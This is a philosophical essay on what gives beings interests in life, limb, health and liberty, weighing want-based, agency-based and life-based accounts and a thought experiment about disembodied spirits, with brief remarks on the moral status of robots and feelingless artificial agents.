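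Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and that he will hate it when it comes, so he isn't missing any relevant information. Parfit thinks his pattern of concern is irrational. A want-based theory of interests can still count the agony as bad for him, but only by including what he will want on Tuesday, because his present wants, however well informed, don't include avoiding it.

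### Wants that adapt to deprivation

Suppose a woman who has spent twenty years in a cell no longer wants to leave. If her interests depend on what she wants now, her captors have ended her interest in liberty by locking her up for long enough.

Her contentment is another case of adaptive preferences, which *Adaptation and illness severity* describes as wants influenced by what people get. Sometimes the cause is ignorance. *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty* quotes Martha Nussbaum's observation that people whose group has never had access to education or to work outside the home may be slow to want them, because they may not know what these things are like. The full-information test can deal with such cases. It helps less with some patients described in *Quality of life in a broader perspective*, which applies Amartya Sen's ideas to health care. These patients are in severe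 physical distress but have lowered their standards until they consider their health fine. They already know a great deal about their illness, but they have come to hope for less.

One response is to disregard adapted wants. *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument* distinguishes several ways of identifying them, including Jon Elster's procedural account and Nussbaum's substantive one. Roughly, a procedural account identifies them by how a person came to have them, and a substantive account by what they are wants for. The procedural approach suits people who tie interests to wants, because it doesn't require a list of things that are good for everybody. But disregarding the captive's contentment doesn't give her a desire to leave. To show that she has an interest in liberty, people who tie interests to wants must count wants she doesn't have, such as those she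 would have had if she had stayed free. But she would have had different wants if she had spent the twenty years in a convent, and choosing the free life as the standard seems to assume that freedom is better for her.

Not every adapted want is suspect, either. If the stranger loses her leg, takes up the cello and comes to love it, she isn't deceived, and it would be insulting to tell her that her new happiness doesn't count. *Adaptation and illness severity* lists three reasons philosophers have given for disregarding adaptive preferences: they are irrational, they undermine autonomy, and counting them would distort the just distribution of resources. The first two are about the person herself, but neither obviously applies to the cellist. The third could be a good reason for a health service to ignore how contented its patients are, but it doesn't show that a contented patient is worse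 off than she thinks.

### Present aims and later ones

The captive wanted her freedom when the door first closed, and she might want it again after a month outside. Whether she has an interest in liberty today therefore depends partly on whether her wants at those other times count. The inference from what an agent intends now to a stake in abilities she will need only later also depends partly on which times count.

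Parfit contrasts two theories of what it is rational to do. On the *self-interest theory*, each person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life go best, giving equal weight to every part of it. On the *present-aim theory*, what she has most reason to do depends on her aims at the time of acting. In its simplest version, she should do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, which for Parfit include intentions and projects.

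Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. The self-interest theory requires him to give his later values the same weight as his present ones, so he shouldn't, for instance, sign a radical petition if it would embarrass his middle-aged self badly enough. Parfit replies that the young man can give them equal weight only if he treats his values as mere preferences. If he thinks his future values are worthless, he can't sensibly let them count equally.

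A defender of the self-interest theory could say that reasons extend over time, so that anyone who will have a reason later has it now. Parfit answers by comparing "now" with "I". The self-interest theorist already accepts that one person can have a reason that another lacks, and if so, a person can also have a reason at one time and lack it at another. Parfit adds that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he later changed his mind. He did lose the desire, without coming to think less of poetry, and it is hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems. If past wants can lose their force because they are past, a theorist needs to explain why future wants should count now.

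On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, a stranger who cares only about crossing the road may have no reason to protect abilities she will need next year. Parfit prefers a *critical* version, on which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. It could require her to have some concern for her whole future, though not to care about it most.

All of this concerns reasons, and Parfit separates theories about what a person should do from theories about what is in her interests. He holds that all plausible theories about her interests give equal weight to every part of her future. One of these is the theory that her good consists in fulfilling her desires, which counts her desires *throughout her life*. He also doubts that it makes sense to ask what is in the interests of "me-now", since interests seem to belong to a person, not to a person at a moment. A want-based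 theory like this can therefore accept that next year's wants bear on the stranger's interests today, even if she has no reason today to care about them.

### McMahan on stakes that weaken over time

In *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, Jeff McMahan does let time affect the interests themselves. On his account, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how closely she is related now to herself at the time she receives it. This relation consists mainly of psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or character trait, or forming a desire and later satisfying it. It is a matter of degree and usually weakens over the years, whereas being the same person is all or nothing.

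McMahan doesn't give a formula, but the simplest one multiplies the two quantities. Suppose that having two good legs is worth 10 units to the stranger in any year, and that the strength of her relation to herself is 1 next year, 0.8 in ten years and 0.4 in forty. Her present interest in having two good legs in those years is then 10, 8 and 4 units. She has an interest now in her later abilities, but it is smaller the more distant they are.

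Parfit had already argued that it can be rational to care less about one's more distant future, if the reason is that psychological connections weaken and not merely that time passes. He did not conclude that the future matters less to how well one's life goes. He discusses a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. Parfit says the boy is doing what will probably be much worse for himself, and wants to criticise him morally, as we would if he imposed the same risk on somebody else. On McMahan's account, the boy's present interest in avoiding that death is itself weaker than his interest in avoiding a similar death next year.

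One of McMahan's examples suggests that a person's interest in having an ability in the future depends more on her psychological connection to her future self than her interest in avoiding pain does. In the example, a process will erase all of someone's memories, beliefs and desires while her brain remains conscious, and her body will be tortured immediately afterwards. McMahan thinks it is rational for her to fear the torture. But he thinks that continuity of consciousness alone gives her much less reason, if any, to care about future benefits, which would presumably include being able to walk.

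The account also helps with the stranger who takes up the cello. McMahan points out that a harm can change a person's life so much that she later has different friends, work and values, and can reasonably be glad of the life she has. He still thinks that an injury to an adult is against her interests, because it frustrates strong interests she had at the time. So a want-based theorist doesn't have to count the lost leg as a gain just because the stranger's later wants suit her new life. This argument doesn't cover someone who was deprived from birth and never had the earlier wants.

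### Two replies about the future

Defenders of the argument from agency can say that intentions connect a person to her future in a way that wishes don't. Parfit notes that we want some things only on condition that we still want them when the time comes. I may now want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like it then. People often form intentions so that they will act whether they feel like it or not. A woman who books a dentist's appointment for June expects that she won't want to go. She is counting on her later self to get there, so she already has some stake in being free and well enough to go.

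This reply shows that an agent's present aims can extend beyond her present wishes, but it covers only the abilities her plans require. A woman who starts a four-year nursing course needs good health and a fairly wide range of abilities for four years, but she doesn't yet need to be able to row. She can also drop out, because an intention, unlike a promise to someone else, lapses if she changes her mind. So Regan's objection about agents with narrow purposes is still a problem for it.

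The other reply is that people can know they will have later aims without knowing what those aims will be. The stranger has formed new intentions every day since she was small, which is excellent evidence that she will go on doing so. On the present-aim theory, those later aims give her no reason to act unless she cares about them now, but they can still affect her interests. Suppose a thief secretly empties the pension of a 30-year-old woman who has never thought about retirement. She has surely lost something already, although she may not want the money for another thirty-five years.

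The man who will move to Leeds in ten years and support the team there is in a different position from the woman with the pension. This Saturday's match will be long over by the time he cares about such things, whereas her pension will still be gone when she wants it. A lost leg is like the pension, because it doesn't grow back before the later wants arrive. With this condition added, the step from future intentions to a present stake is much more plausible than it first looked, at least for lasting losses. But it still depends on the wants she will in fact have. If she will never want anything that needs the leg, losing it will frustrate no later want.

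The reply works better for limb, health and liberty than for life. The stranger's later wants can count against losing a leg because she will be there to have them. If she dies tonight, she will have no later wants. A want-based theorist could count the wants she would have had if she had lived, but then it is hard to see why he should ignore wants that a lifetime of confinement has prevented. On that view, a woman born in captivity would have an interest in liberty even if she had never wanted it and never would.

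## The view that interests come from life or feeling

A girl born in captivity wants hardly anything on her first day and intends nothing, but illness is already bad for her. Some philosophers conclude that interests depend neither on what people want nor on their being agents. They agree with the argument from agency that the helpers can impute interests to the stranger without asking her, but they think this is because she is alive, or because she has a mind to which things can matter.

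### An interest in health

Hershenov, in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, argues that every living thing has an interest in its own healthy development. He distinguishes what is in someone's interest from what she takes an interest in. For example, eating vegetables is in a child's interest even if she refuses to eat them. He also divides interests into contingent and necessary ones. A woman's interest in philosophy is contingent, because she acquired it through her upbringing and would lose it if disease destroyed the parts of her brain that supported it. Her interest in health is necessary, because no living thing can flourish without some health. So for Hershenov, necessary interests come from being alive rather than from being an agent, as they do in the argument from agency.

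Hershenov's main argument starts from the claim that falling into a coma harms a person and waking up benefits her. He thinks harms and benefits are changes from one level of well-being to another, so a comatose patient must have some level of well-being, even if it is zero. He concludes that a being with no mind at all can have a welfare, which probably consists only in its health.

But Hershenov also holds that death is a great harm to people because of the valuable life they miss, and the dead have no level of well-being, not even zero. If missing a good future explains why death is bad, it can also explain why a coma is bad, even if the patient has no level of well-being while she is unconscious.

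Hershenov accepts that a blade of grass literally has an interest in sunlight, though its future is worth so little that the interest carries very little weight. He doesn't accept the same about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its base to recharge. If its owner starts using it as a clothes rack and it later can no longer clean carpets, it isn't malfunctioning, because it only ever had the purposes people gave it. A tree used the same way still does better or worse as its health changes. Organisms also grow, heal and regulate themselves far more than a Roomba does. He allows that machines will seem to have something more like well-being as they come closer to maintaining themselves.

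This view supports interests in life, health and limb, since losing a leg impairs healthy human functioning. An interest in liberty is harder to support, because a prisoner can be perfectly healthy.

### Needs and harm

Some philosophers start from needs instead. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, distinguished two senses of "need". In the first, a car needs oil because it can't run without it, though running out is no tragedy for the car. In the second, a child needs a good meal because she will be harmed without one. David Wiggins, in *Claims of Need*, also used harm to define the needs that matter most in ethics. Roughly, a person has such a need for something if she will be harmed without it, however events might realistically and acceptably turn out.

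The definition separates needs from strong wants, but the helpers can't learn from it what harms the stranger. If harming someone means invading one of their interests, as Feinberg thinks, the helpers must know the stranger's interests before they can work out her needs.

In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi explain harm in terms of needs, rather than the other way round. A being needs something *absolutely* if it has a need for it and can't give that need up. A hunger striker can refuse food but can't stop needing it, whereas a would-be murderer no longer needs a weapon once he changes his mind. They also use a grammatical test to tell whether a need belongs to the being itself. If a king has ordered Tom's execution, Tom may need to be executed, but it doesn't follow that he *has a need* to be executed.

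On their account, someone harms a being by damaging it in a way that reduces its power to meet its needs, or by causing or prolonging conditions that interfere with that power. Someone also harms a person by causing or prolonging conditions that interfere with the capacities to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life, which Rawls thought essential to citizens.

Their example of a jaguar in a zoo shows how this could support an interest in liberty. The jaguar probably eats more regularly than it would in the wild, but it can't hunt. McLeod and colleagues conclude that captivity typically harms the jaguar because it can't use all its powers for meeting its needs. Similarly, a prison cell would keep the stranger from finding her own food and shelter, even if the guards brought her both.

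This resembles the argument from agency, since a power to meet one's needs is a power to do things. But an organism's needs depend largely on what kind of organism it is, not on what it might come to intend. A hand counts because people use hands to feed and protect themselves, whether or not the stranger will ever want to make pottery. Like the argument from agency, the account may fail to cover mild, fleeting pain. McLeod and colleagues say that such pain is bad in itself but may not be a harm, because it may leave a person's powers intact.

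They also say only that meeting an absolute need will *typically* benefit an organism, and within limits. A doctor can know what a patient needs to survive and also that the patient's life will be wretched if she does. In that case, the patient's needs don't settle whether survival is in her interest.

### Wants and awareness

Feinberg thinks that living things without minds have no interests. In his view, interests are made out of desires and aims, which require something like belief. A creature that wants one thing in order to get another must expect the first to lead to the second. Trees have no such expectations, so he concludes that they have no desires and therefore no interests.

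Feinberg thinks that people who call a plant flourishing are really talking about human interests. For example, a gardener pinches off a bush's dead flowers before the seeds form, so that the bush will flower again. People then call the bush flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated its tendency to produce seeds. His account is less convincing for weeds, which also flourish, usually to nobody's benefit. Feinberg has to call such talk of weeds irony or metaphor, but a botanist who reports that a weed is flourishing is surely using neither.

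Feinberg has a better argument, based on whom caretakers act for. When somebody leaves money for the care of a dog, the trustee looks out for the dog. The people who maintain the Taj Mahal are only custodians, because the building has no good of its own to protect. A dog has appetites and simple purposes, and its welfare consists in satisfying them together. A tree is closer to the Taj Mahal, because nothing can satisfy or frustrate a tree. The argument fits Railton's demand that a person's good be able to engage him.

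### Being acted on

According to the argument from agency, an injury is a loss because of what the injured person can no longer do. Reader (2007), in *The Other Side of Agency*, argues that philosophers who define people by what they do miss half of what people are. She uses the word *patient* for anyone who is acted on, not only for people receiving medical care. She objects that philosophers associate being a person with action, capability, choice and independence, and treat their opposites as lapses from being fully a person.

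Reader argues that action, capability, choice and independence each depend on their opposites. A woman who lifts a cup must feel its weight, or she isn't lifting it. A body that can move objects can also be confined by walls. A mother who chooses a school for her daughter can choose only among the schools on offer. Even the most independent adult relies on air, food and years of past care from other people. Reader concludes that being acted on, incapable and dependent is as much a part of being a person as acting is.

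The examples show that human agents are always patients too, but defenders of the argument from agency can accept this, since they already hold that agents are vulnerable. Also, one thing can depend on another without the two being equally important. An orchestra needs a floor to sit on, but the floor isn't as much a part of the concert as the music.

Reader's examples of violence make a stronger case. She describes women who can neither fight an attacker nor escape, and who endure the violence while protecting the people near them as best they can. Reader says such endurance isn't action but is still a way of being a person. Protecting a child looks very much like carrying out an intention, so the example may involve more agency than she thinks. But a woman too badly hurt to protect anyone would still be living through something terrible, and its effect on her plans would be a small part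 of what made it terrible.

Reader writes about what persons are and doesn't offer a theory of interests. But if she is right, the helpers will leave things out by listing only what the stranger may become unable to do. It also matters to the stranger whether she is in pain and whether anyone stays with her, even if neither affects what she can do afterwards.

Amartya Sen preferred to think about people's capabilities because he found "need" a more passive idea. Reader answers that everyone has needs all the time, including people who are busy meeting them. A woman who breaks a window because she is running out of air is acting to meet a need. A need makes someone passive only when it is unmet and they can't meet it themselves, like the stranger in the road.

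The philosopher Eva Kittay agrees with Reader that philosophers have neglected dependency. But according to Reader, Kittay objects that patients can become equal citizens only if others recognise them as agents.

### Animals that act on motives

Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, still treats agency as the source of interests but attributes it to every animal that can feel. He begins by arguing that a creature enjoys the taste of a cherry only if it wants that taste for its own sake. A grower who tastes cherries only to check whether they are ripe gets no pleasure from satisfying the desire to taste them.

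A want needs something to direct it, and Wilcox thinks a *cognitive map*, a mental layout of an animal's surroundings, can do this even if the animal has no belief it could put into words. Rats, cats and fish seem to use such maps. People use them too, as when someone can find a book in her messy office but couldn't direct her partner to it over the phone. A want combined with such a map can give an animal a motive, which it can act on without thinking about it, much as a tennis professional returns a serve for good reasons she couldn't list afterwards.

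A critic could say that real agents must also be able to reflect on their motives and endorse or reject them. Wilcox replies, following Mark Rowlands, that this only raises the same problem at a higher level. If acting on one's strongest motive isn't control, then endorsing a motive because of one's strongest higher-level motive isn't control either.

Wilcox argues separately for the two interests that follow from agency. An agent has an interest in continued existence because death would prevent it from doing things it wants to do. It has an interest in liberty because interference overrides its choice, even when the interference is for its own good. He thinks this matters even if the agent doesn't want a choice or see value in having one. The interest in liberty is more limited in agents that can't understand the effects of what they do.

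Because the argument about life depends on the wants an agent already has, it would give a dog that wants only to reach its bowl very little interest in living until the next day, as with a stranger who wants only to cross the road. The argument about liberty doesn't depend on existing wants, so it is closer to a case for a necessary interest. But Wilcox supports it mainly by comparison with the value of control for people who can reflect on their choices, which won't persuade someone who doubts that a dog's choices have the same kind of value.

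### Newborns, dementia and dogs

The accounts can be compared by applying them to the same four beings. The table shows whether each being has interests of its own.

| Account | Newborn | Person in late dementia | Dog | Agent that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from agency | not until it forms intentions | while she forms intentions | if it forms intentions | yes |
| Hershenov | yes | yes | yes | if alive; perhaps if a conscious machine |
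| Feinberg | perhaps, if it feels pain | while some wants and beliefs remain | yes | unclear |
| McLeod and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | only if it is an organism |
| Wilcox | if it can feel | while she can feel | yes | no such agent exists |

Not everyone in the table discusses every case. Hershenov accepts that newborns and people with dementia have interests, and his claim about all living things covers dogs. Feinberg doesn't mention dementia by name, but he says that patients with irreversible brain damage who are no longer aware of anything have no interests, and admits that this may seem shocking. Wilcox writes about animals, so the entries for newborns and dementia are inferred from his view.

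On the argument from agency, a newborn's later intentions can be a reason against her losing a leg but, like her later wants, not against her dying. Feinberg says a newborn may at first lack even the simple beliefs that interests require, and that people protect the interests she will soon have. But he also suggests that feeling pain may be enough to give her an interest already. If it is, not every interest is made up of desires and beliefs.

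Hershenov discusses Margo, a real patient with dementia whom a medical student called one of the happiest people he knew. She painted the same circles every day, read from random places in a mystery novel and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. She still intended to paint, so she was an agent by the definition in the seven steps, and she has some interests on every account in the table.

The accounts disagree about patients who have lost all awareness. Hershenov imagines a scarce serum that could cure a person with severe dementia or give a healthy kitten the mind of a person. Nearly everyone would give it to the patient, and he thinks this is because she has an interest in health appropriate to a human being. But people might also choose her out of loyalty to the person she used to be, or for her family's sake, so the example doesn't show that she still has an interest in being cured.

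People can also lose agency through mistreatment. *Agent and Object* describes women brought up in a closed religious community who learn to have no will except their husbands'. If abuse can't destroy someone's agency, it seems less bad than people think, but if it can, later abuse seems to harm the victim less. The paper accepts that abuse can destroy agency and argues that other people then have positive obligations to the victim. A defender of the seven steps can say that most such women still form intentions every day, even if they rarely question whose purposes they serve. If a woman had lost even the ability to form intentions, she could still fall ill and feel pain, so accounts based on life or feeling could much more easily explain how further abuse harms her.

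### An agent that feels nothing

The seven steps allow for an agent that can't feel anything, but Wilcox thinks such an agent is impossible. He argues that every agent must want something for its own sake, or it would have no reason to pursue the means to anything. He then assumes that satisfying such a want produces a pleasant feeling. But even if all pleasure comes from satisfied wants, it doesn't follow that every satisfied want brings pleasure. A being might pursue and achieve its ends without feeling anything.

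Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, describes Artemis, an agent who never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. She might be an alien or a robot. She forms reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, knows enough about her situation and acts on her conclusions, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen calls her autonomous, which requires more than forming intentions.

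One might doubt that Artemis could have reasons to do anything. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every switched-off radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains his behaviour without making sense of it. Some philosophers think that what he lacks is feeling. Mogensen thinks his behaviour would also make sense if he judged that turning on radios was worthwhile, and Artemis can make judgements.

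He argues, however, that nothing can be good or bad for her. If welfare consists in pleasure, this follows directly. Mogensen thinks the best desire theories have the same implication, because they count only desires that involve some feeling towards their object. Many of the goods other philosophers list, such as loving relationships, also involve emotion. His more general reason is that what is good for someone can't leave her entirely unmoved. He imagines Stan, a city lawyer who sincerely believes small-town life would be best for him but becomes glum whenever he tries it. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong. Everything leaves Artemis unmoved, so on this view she has no welfare to gain or lose.

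If Mogensen is right, Artemis is a counterexample to the claim that agency is enough for having interests. Locking her in a cell would stop her from doing what she judged worthwhile, but it wouldn't leave her worse off. Burri would disagree, because she thinks whatever thwarts an agent's projects is bad for that agent as an agent. Mogensen also admits that some philosophers count knowledge or self-government as good for a person regardless of what she feels. He doubts that Artemis must have access to every such good, but doesn't claim to have ruled them all out.

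Mogensen still thinks that other people can wrong Artemis. If someone secretly adds meat to a vegan housemate's stew because he thinks she needs the protein, he wrongs her even if she avoids meat for the sake of animals rather than her own good. So respecting her choices isn't just a way of promoting her welfare. Mogensen also thinks it would not be permissible to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry, and that their autonomy explains why. He is less sure whether an autonomous being must also be conscious to have this moral standing.

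His practical example is artificial systems, which he thinks might be conscious and have goals and plans without being able to feel pleasure or pain, partly because several theories hold that emotions involve sensing the state of one's own body. If such a system can't be better or worse off, people may have to respect its choices without having welfare-based reasons to help it.

### Who is regarded as an agent

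In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that people must treat anything that behaves like an agent as one. They accept the sceptic's point that no amount of observed behaviour proves that another being has a mind. They then compare the mistake of treating a non-agent as an agent with the mistake of treating an agent as a non-agent.

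Suppose a woman meets a robot that behaves exactly like an agent. She violates an agent's rights if she treats the robot as a mere thing and it is an agent, but not if she treats it as an agent and it isn't one. Beyleveld and Pattinson assume that Gewirth has shown that every agent has an exceptionless duty to respect the rights of all other agents. She must therefore avoid treating an agent as a mere thing, and she can do so by treating the robot as an agent.

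This also gives them an answer about Artemis. They count the ability to feel pain among the capacities an agent must have, so if she feels nothing, she isn't an agent in their sense. But other people can't confirm that she feels nothing, so they must treat her as an agent.

Søren Holm and John Coggon objected that this reasoning would require people to treat anything as an agent if it might conceivably be one. Beyleveld and Pattinson deny this, because treating something as an agent means granting it rights and holding it to duties, which nobody can do with a brick. If a being shows only some signs of agency, they think people have weaker duties to it, which become stronger as its behaviour comes closer to an agent's.

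Beyleveld and Pattinson rank beings on four levels. Normal adults are at the top, along with any robots as sophisticated as those in the film *Blade Runner*. Below them are beings whose behaviour leaves room for doubt, such as dolphins and children who are just learning to communicate. Dogs, earthworms, plants and some computers are on the third level, and rocks are at the bottom. The ranking leaves out babies and patients in a persistent vegetative state, because Beyleveld and Pattinson find it unclear where these groups belong. Wilcox would put dogs much higher, since he thinks they act on motives.

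The comparison of mistakes works best when treating something as an agent does no harm to other agents. If a lifeboat has one place left and the crew give it to a robot with no mind, a person may drown. Beyleveld and Pattinson say they have never claimed to offer a precise way of settling every such conflict. Their reasoning also depends on Gewirth's conclusion about rights, so it can't persuade someone who rejects that conclusion.

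Even if the argument succeeds, it shows how people should treat a being, not whether the being has interests. The woman may be right to treat the robot as an agent, and so to act as though switching it off would be bad for it, without any evidence that it would be. The helpers in the road have a different difficulty, because the unconscious stranger isn't behaving like an agent. Beyleveld and Pattinson allow for this by counting the capacity to behave as an agent, and the bodily structures that go with it, as evidence. The helpers can see that she has a human body, and they have good reason to expect her to make plans again when she wakes up.

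## Whether a disembodied agent could be harmed

Nearly everything that could harm the stranger would do so through her body. The car broke her leg, an infection might follow, and a cell could hold her only because her body can't pass through walls. So perhaps she has interests in life, limb, health and liberty mainly because she is a living body, rather than because she is an agent. If people are vulnerable only because they have bodies, the four interests belong to human beings and other animals, not to agents as such.

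To test whether an agent needs a body to be vulnerable, we can imagine one without a body, a *spirit*, and ask whether it could lose anything that matters to it as an agent. This doesn't require believing in spirits. If a spirit could suffer such a loss, bodies are not the only source of vulnerability.

### Shells and scarcity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined people "clad perhaps like giant land crabs with an impenetrable carapace". They could not injure one another, and they would extract their food from the air through an internal chemical process. Hart thought that rules against violence, and the simplest rules of property, would then lose the special status they have for us. As things are, a legal system's other rules would be pointless without these. He called the need for these rules a "natural" necessity because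 it depends on facts about human beings that could have been different.

Hart returned to the idea in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he lists five truisms about human life. The first is that people sometimes attack each other and are normally vulnerable to attack. He says this is not a necessary truth, since some animals have shells that make them virtually immune from attack by their own species. If people became like that, one obvious reason for the rule "Thou shalt not kill" would vanish. He also thinks that concepts such as harm, danger and disease depend on the general wish to go on living. It seems to follow that nobody could harm a spirit whose survival was never in doubt.

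But Hart was explaining why societies have certain rules, and people can have interests that no rule protects. He mentions societies whose laws denied slaves any protection from violence, and those slaves had as much interest in being safe from it as their owners did. The crabs he imagines are safe from blows, but they could still be harmed. Several of them could push a boulder across the mouth of a cave while another was inside, and the trapped crab would lose its liberty even if it was uninjured and well fed.

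David Hume had made a similar claim about justice. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he started from people's many natural wants and their limited means of satisfying them. In *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), he imagined changing people's situation. If nature supplied everything they could want, property would be useless, because anyone who lost a thing could take another just as good. Justice would also be useless if everyone cared as much about other people as about themselves, or if food were so short that most people would starve whatever they did. Human life lies between these extremes. Philosophers now call the conditions that give justice a use the *circumstances of justice*.

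Spirits could still come into conflict, even though they need no food, clothes or houses and so may seem to live in Hume's world of plenty. Plenty prevents conflict only over things that have substitutes. If two spirits want to do different things with one particular lamp, having more lamps won't resolve their conflict.

A being can also fall outside the circumstances of justice and still be easy to harm. Hume's example is a species of rational creatures, living among people, who are too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain what people did to them. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, Hume restricts true society to rough equals, whose interests help determine the conventions of justice. The weak creatures have no such influence, although they are especially vulnerable.

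### Two spirits and one lamp

Suppose two spirits, A and B, live in a world that contains a lamp. Each can light or darken it by will alone. A intends the lamp to be lit at noon, and B intends it to be dark then. It can't be both, so at most one of them succeeds.

This conclusion doesn't depend on what spirits are made of or how they act on lamps. A succeeds only if the lamp is lit at noon, and B succeeds only if it isn't. Making one spirit stronger or quicker might change which of them wins, but they could never both win. Because they can't both decide the state of the same lamp, they can get in each other's way without competing for space as bodies do.

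So sharing a world is enough to make agents vulnerable in one respect, since another agent can thwart their intentions. This requires only that at least two agents can affect the same thing and might intend incompatible results. Two spirits that could each affect only their own lamp, and did not care about the other's, would never clash. But they would hardly share a world in the relevant sense, because nothing one did would change what the other could do.

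Intending only to *try* to darken the lamp would not protect B from failure, because trying to darken it means aiming for it to go dark. If B doesn't mind whether the lamp goes dark, it isn't trying to darken it.

### One failure and a lasting obstacle

If the lamp is lit at noon, B has failed once but hasn't lost any ability, just as a chess player who loses a game can still play tomorrow. It is not obvious that B has been harmed.

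The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* describes a difficulty of this kind for John Stuart Mill, who thought that society may restrict a person's freedom to prevent harm to others. Mill counted theft and unwarranted invasions of liberty as harms, as well as bodily injury. Once harm includes more than bodily injury, it is hard to set a limit that isn't arbitrary. If it includes every unfulfilled desire, then whenever two people's desires conflict, at least one of them is harmed whatever they do.

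The size of a setback doesn't determine whether it counts as a harm. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* points out that falling out of love with someone may change that person's life, yet people don't usually think that justice forbids it. For the argument from agency, what matters is whether an event reduces what the agent can do afterwards, and B's failure at noon doesn't.

Suppose that A resolves to keep the lamp lit for ever, and always wins when B tries to darken it. B's powers are as good as before, like the serve of the tennis player in prison, but it can no longer darken this lamp. How much B has lost depends on what else it can do. Suppose there are ten lamps, and tomorrow B will want to control exactly one of them, with each lamp equally likely to be the one. If A holds one lamp, B's chance of success falls from 100% to 90%. If A opposes B at all ten and always wins, B has no chance.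 If A opposes B at all ten but wins each clash only half the time, B's chance is 50%.

In general, let *q* be the probability that A opposes what B tries to do, and let *w* be the probability that A wins when it does. B's chance of success is then

$$1 - qw .$$

A single defeat in the past need not change either number. A policy of opposing B raises *q*, and an increase in A's strength raises *w*. When both are close to 1, B's will has almost no effect, and B is in much the same position as a prisoner, even without being physically confined.

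If B came to want only what A wants, it would stop failing, but it would have no more control over the lamps than before.

The fact that one spirit can thwart another doesn't imply that either can die, be maimed or fall ill, or undergo anything equivalent. Suppose two spirits, A and B, have always existed and can never cease to exist. They never tire, forget anything or become confused, and when they clash, A always wins because it ranks higher. B might fail every day for ever without losing any of its powers. This story is consistent, so a defender of the argument from agency needs the further premise that a spirit's existence, its means of acting or its powers of mind can end or deteriorate.

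### The four interests without a body

Some human interests don't apply to a spirit. Feinberg counts financial sufficiency as a welfare interest, but a spirit that buys nothing has no use for money. A spirit with goals still needs some means to achieve them, though. To find its equivalents of life, limb, health and liberty, we can ask what each one does for a human agent and what would do the same for a spirit.

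| Interest | What it would be for a spirit | What must be possible for the spirit to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Continuing to exist as a being that forms intentions | It can cease to exist, or stop forming intentions for good |
| Limb | Keeping its various means of affecting the world | It can lose one means of acting and keep others |
| Health | Having memory, attention and judgement that work reliably | Its powers of mind can weaken or fail |
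| Liberty | Having room to use the powers it has | Another agent or a lasting obstacle can block it |

If a spirit can light lamps and ring bells, losing its power over bells is like losing a hand. But this injury may be hard to tell from a loss of liberty. When the spirit wills a bell to ring and nothing happens, it may have lost the power, or another spirit may be holding the bell still. A human being can usually tell which has happened by looking at her hand. For a spirit, the two cases differ in that it can ring the bell again once the other spirit stops interfering, but not if it has lost the power.

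The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that spirits of this kind exist. In *Of the Substance of the Angels Absolutely Considered*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that there must be creatures without bodies, because a perfect universe would include creatures with intellects. He holds that understanding can't be the activity of a body, since every body is limited to "here" and "now".

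Aquinas also argues that angels can't perish naturally. A thing perishes, he says, when its form separates from its matter. A bronze circle can lose its roundness if someone bends the bronze, but a circle as such can't, because roundness belongs to what it is. An angel is a form without matter, so it has no matter to separate from.

This argument at most rules out one way of ceasing to exist. A thing that can't break into parts might still fade away, as a sound does. Aquinas himself accepts that angels depend on God and would cease to exist if he stopped preserving them, though nothing else could destroy them. He doesn't call this perishing, because the angel has no tendency to decay that would cause it. But any plans an angel had would end just as completely as if it had perished.

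If nothing could end a spirit's existence, it is doubtful that the spirit would have a stake in continuing to exist, just as someone has no stake in a bet she can't lose. It might even be worse off than a mortal, because it couldn't end its existence if it no longer wanted to exist. Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, discusses a play by Karel Čapek about a 342-year-old woman whom an elixir has kept alive. She has become bored and cold, finds everything joyless, and refuses to take the elixir again.

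Health and liberty also look different for Aquinas's angels. A human mind is sometimes understanding and sometimes only able to understand, whereas an angel is always understanding, so it could never faint. Aquinas thinks that only bodies have limits in space, so no one could lock an angel in a cell. But he adds that every creature is limited by its own nature. A spirit with limited powers could still meet a stronger one that obstructed it, and Aquinas thinks there are far more angels than material things. A loss of liberty is therefore easier to imagine for such a spirit than a loss of health or limb.

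### Agents that might escape

The lamp example involves two limited agents who act in time and can disagree. Agents of other kinds may have less to fear.

Hume imagined human beings who each had every faculty needed to survive and reproduce, and who had no dealings with each other. He thought that such a solitary being would be incapable of justice. A spirit alone in its world would have nobody to oppose it, but it could still fail, because its lamp might run out of oil. It might even frustrate its own aims, by burning the last of the oil on Monday and wanting light on Tuesday. It would be completely safe only if nothing could happen against its will, and its safety would then come from its power rather than from being alone.

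Agents who never disagree can still thwart each other by accident. Hart says that angels who were never tempted to harm others would need no rules against doing so, but even they could have such accidents. Suppose the lamp has a switch that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. A and B both find the lamp dark, want it lit, and press the switch. The second press turns the lamp off again.

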